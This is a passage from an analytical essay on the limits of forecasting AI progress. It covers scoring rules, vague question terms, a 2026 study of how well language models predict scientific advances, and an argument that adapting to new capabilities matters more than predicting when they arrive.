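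In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Nuño Sempere writes that people who do well on short-term questions often learn that things change more slowly than they expect. Expecting slow change may hurt their forecasts over longer periods. Sempere adds that predicting no change can look like skill until something happens, as with a catastrophe that has a 2% chance of occurring each year.

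The Brier score shows how serious this is. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the catastrophe happens once in 50 years, a forecaster who says 2% every year has a total score of 0.98, and one who says 0% every year has 1.00. The first forecaster finishes only 0.02 ahead and was behind until the catastrophe happened. A logarithmic score separates them more sharply because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who said 0% about something that happened.

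Every January, organisers could pick 50 benchmarks and ask forecasters how likely the best score on each is to jump by more than three years of normal progress by December. If the true chance were 5% on each, two or three jumps would occur in an average year. Forecasters would learn within a few years whether their probabilities were too low, though a single advance in language models could still cause several jumps together.

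Vague terms are another problem. Even a question about computation per dollar must define a FLOP, since numbers may take up 64, 16 or 8 bits, and a multiplication followed by an addition can count as one operation or two. Sempere likes an approach from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, which combines several overlapping questions into an index. An index captures a loose concept better than any single question, but it takes more work and is dull to forecast.

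He also complains that platforms pay forecasters poorly or not at all, so most spend little time on each question and many leave as their careers advance. Scoring rules can discourage forecasters from sharing what they know, though working in teams partly fixes this. Forecasts about AI also rarely inform a particular decision. He would rather forecasters studied a topic in depth and wrote a report that contains predictions.

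The evidence on long-range forecasts is mixed. Sempere quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. In a later study, experts' forecasts 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07, better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. But those forecasts concerned variables that change slowly, so they provide little evidence about how well experts can forecast jumps.

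### Can AI systems forecast advances?

An AI system can answer thousands of questions without pay, which would remove some of these obstacles if its answers were good. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. They tested each model's foresight on advances from after its training data ended.

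They turned the advances into 17,429 questions of four kinds:

- Will this advance happen by a given date? Some questions described the real result and others an altered version that had not happened.
- Which of four technical approaches will achieve it?
- How would you solve the problem?
- In which month will the advance become public?

The models were good at recognising the right approach. GPT-5.4, the strongest, chose it 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When asked whether an advance would happen, GPT-5.4 was right 49% of the time and no model exceeded 53%, whereas answering "no" every time would have scored 57%. The models were also overconfident on these questions, by 16 to 31 percentage points on average.

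All six models predicted dates that were too late, with median errors from four months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o. Part of this lateness comes from how the researchers chose the questions. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, and every advance in the study was public by March 2026, so any guess after that counted as too late. The study could not count a correct prediction that some other advance would take until 2028. Wu and colleagues also note that always answering with the average date would have beaten every model, but a real forecaster doesn't know that average in advance.

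One question avoided this problem because its answer was still unknown. In April 2026 the best score on a version of OSWorld, which tests computer use, was 79.6%, and the models had to predict when it would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than any of them had predicted. This result is suggestive, but it is only one case.

Wu and colleagues then gave people and GPT-4o the same evidence about 100 advances in AI. People were 73% accurate at predicting whether an advance would happen, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. They also did better at choosing approaches and predicting dates. However, many of the events had already happened when people answered, and half-remembered news may have helped them even though they were told to skip anything they recognised. GPT-4o was also much weaker than GPT-5.4 at choosing approaches, proposing solutions and predicting dates, and the study came before the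 GPT-6 models, so it can't show whether people still have an advantage over the best systems.

For now, the results support using AI systems to list ways a jump might happen, and leaving the probabilities to people or statistical models. Even that use needs care, because when GPT-5.4 had to propose a solution without being given options, it scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to what scientists later did.

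### Adapting instead of predicting

The newsletter AI as Normal Technology doubts that anyone needs to predict breakthroughs. It argues that people want to predict them because they assume new capabilities will affect society quickly, but even breakthrough technologies spread slowly. Electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories. Waymo, Google's former self-driving car project, began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. There was little doubt that such cars would one day work, so governments had time to plan compensation for drivers who would lose their jobs. They mostly didn't, and some now want to ban the cars. Better forecasts would not have fixed this lack of planning.

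AI Impacts' data on medicine give this view some support. Penicillin was a breakthrough against syphilis, but it did not suddenly reduce American deaths from the disease by as much as ten years of progress at the earlier rate would have.

Other capabilities had effects almost at once. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three weeks after the first nuclear test. *A prior for technological discontinuities* mentions radar, which improved greatly during the Second World War through heavy state funding and made German submarines much less effective. Software can spread even faster because most users already own the equipment. New York City's schools restricted access to ChatGPT about five weeks after its release.

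In the fast cases, one party could act alone. A government could build and use the bomb without waiting for anybody else to change, and a student could use ChatGPT without the school's agreement. Change was slower with electric motors, which factories had to reorganise around, and with self-driving cars, which need permission to operate. AI as Normal Technology begins by asking whether AI could hack into critical infrastructure, but its examples of slow change are factories and cars, which differ from hacking because an attacker doesn't need the victim to adopt anything.

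Adapting also depends on a forecast, though an easier one. Governments could prepare for self-driving cars only if they believed that the cars would eventually work, even without a date. How precise the date must be depends on how long preparation takes:

warning needed = time to prepare − time from capability to effect

If preparation takes three years and deployment takes fifteen, a government can wait until the capability exists to start preparing. If the effect follows the capability within a month, the government needs almost three years' notice, more than twice the longest warning that Snell and colleagues' method could give.
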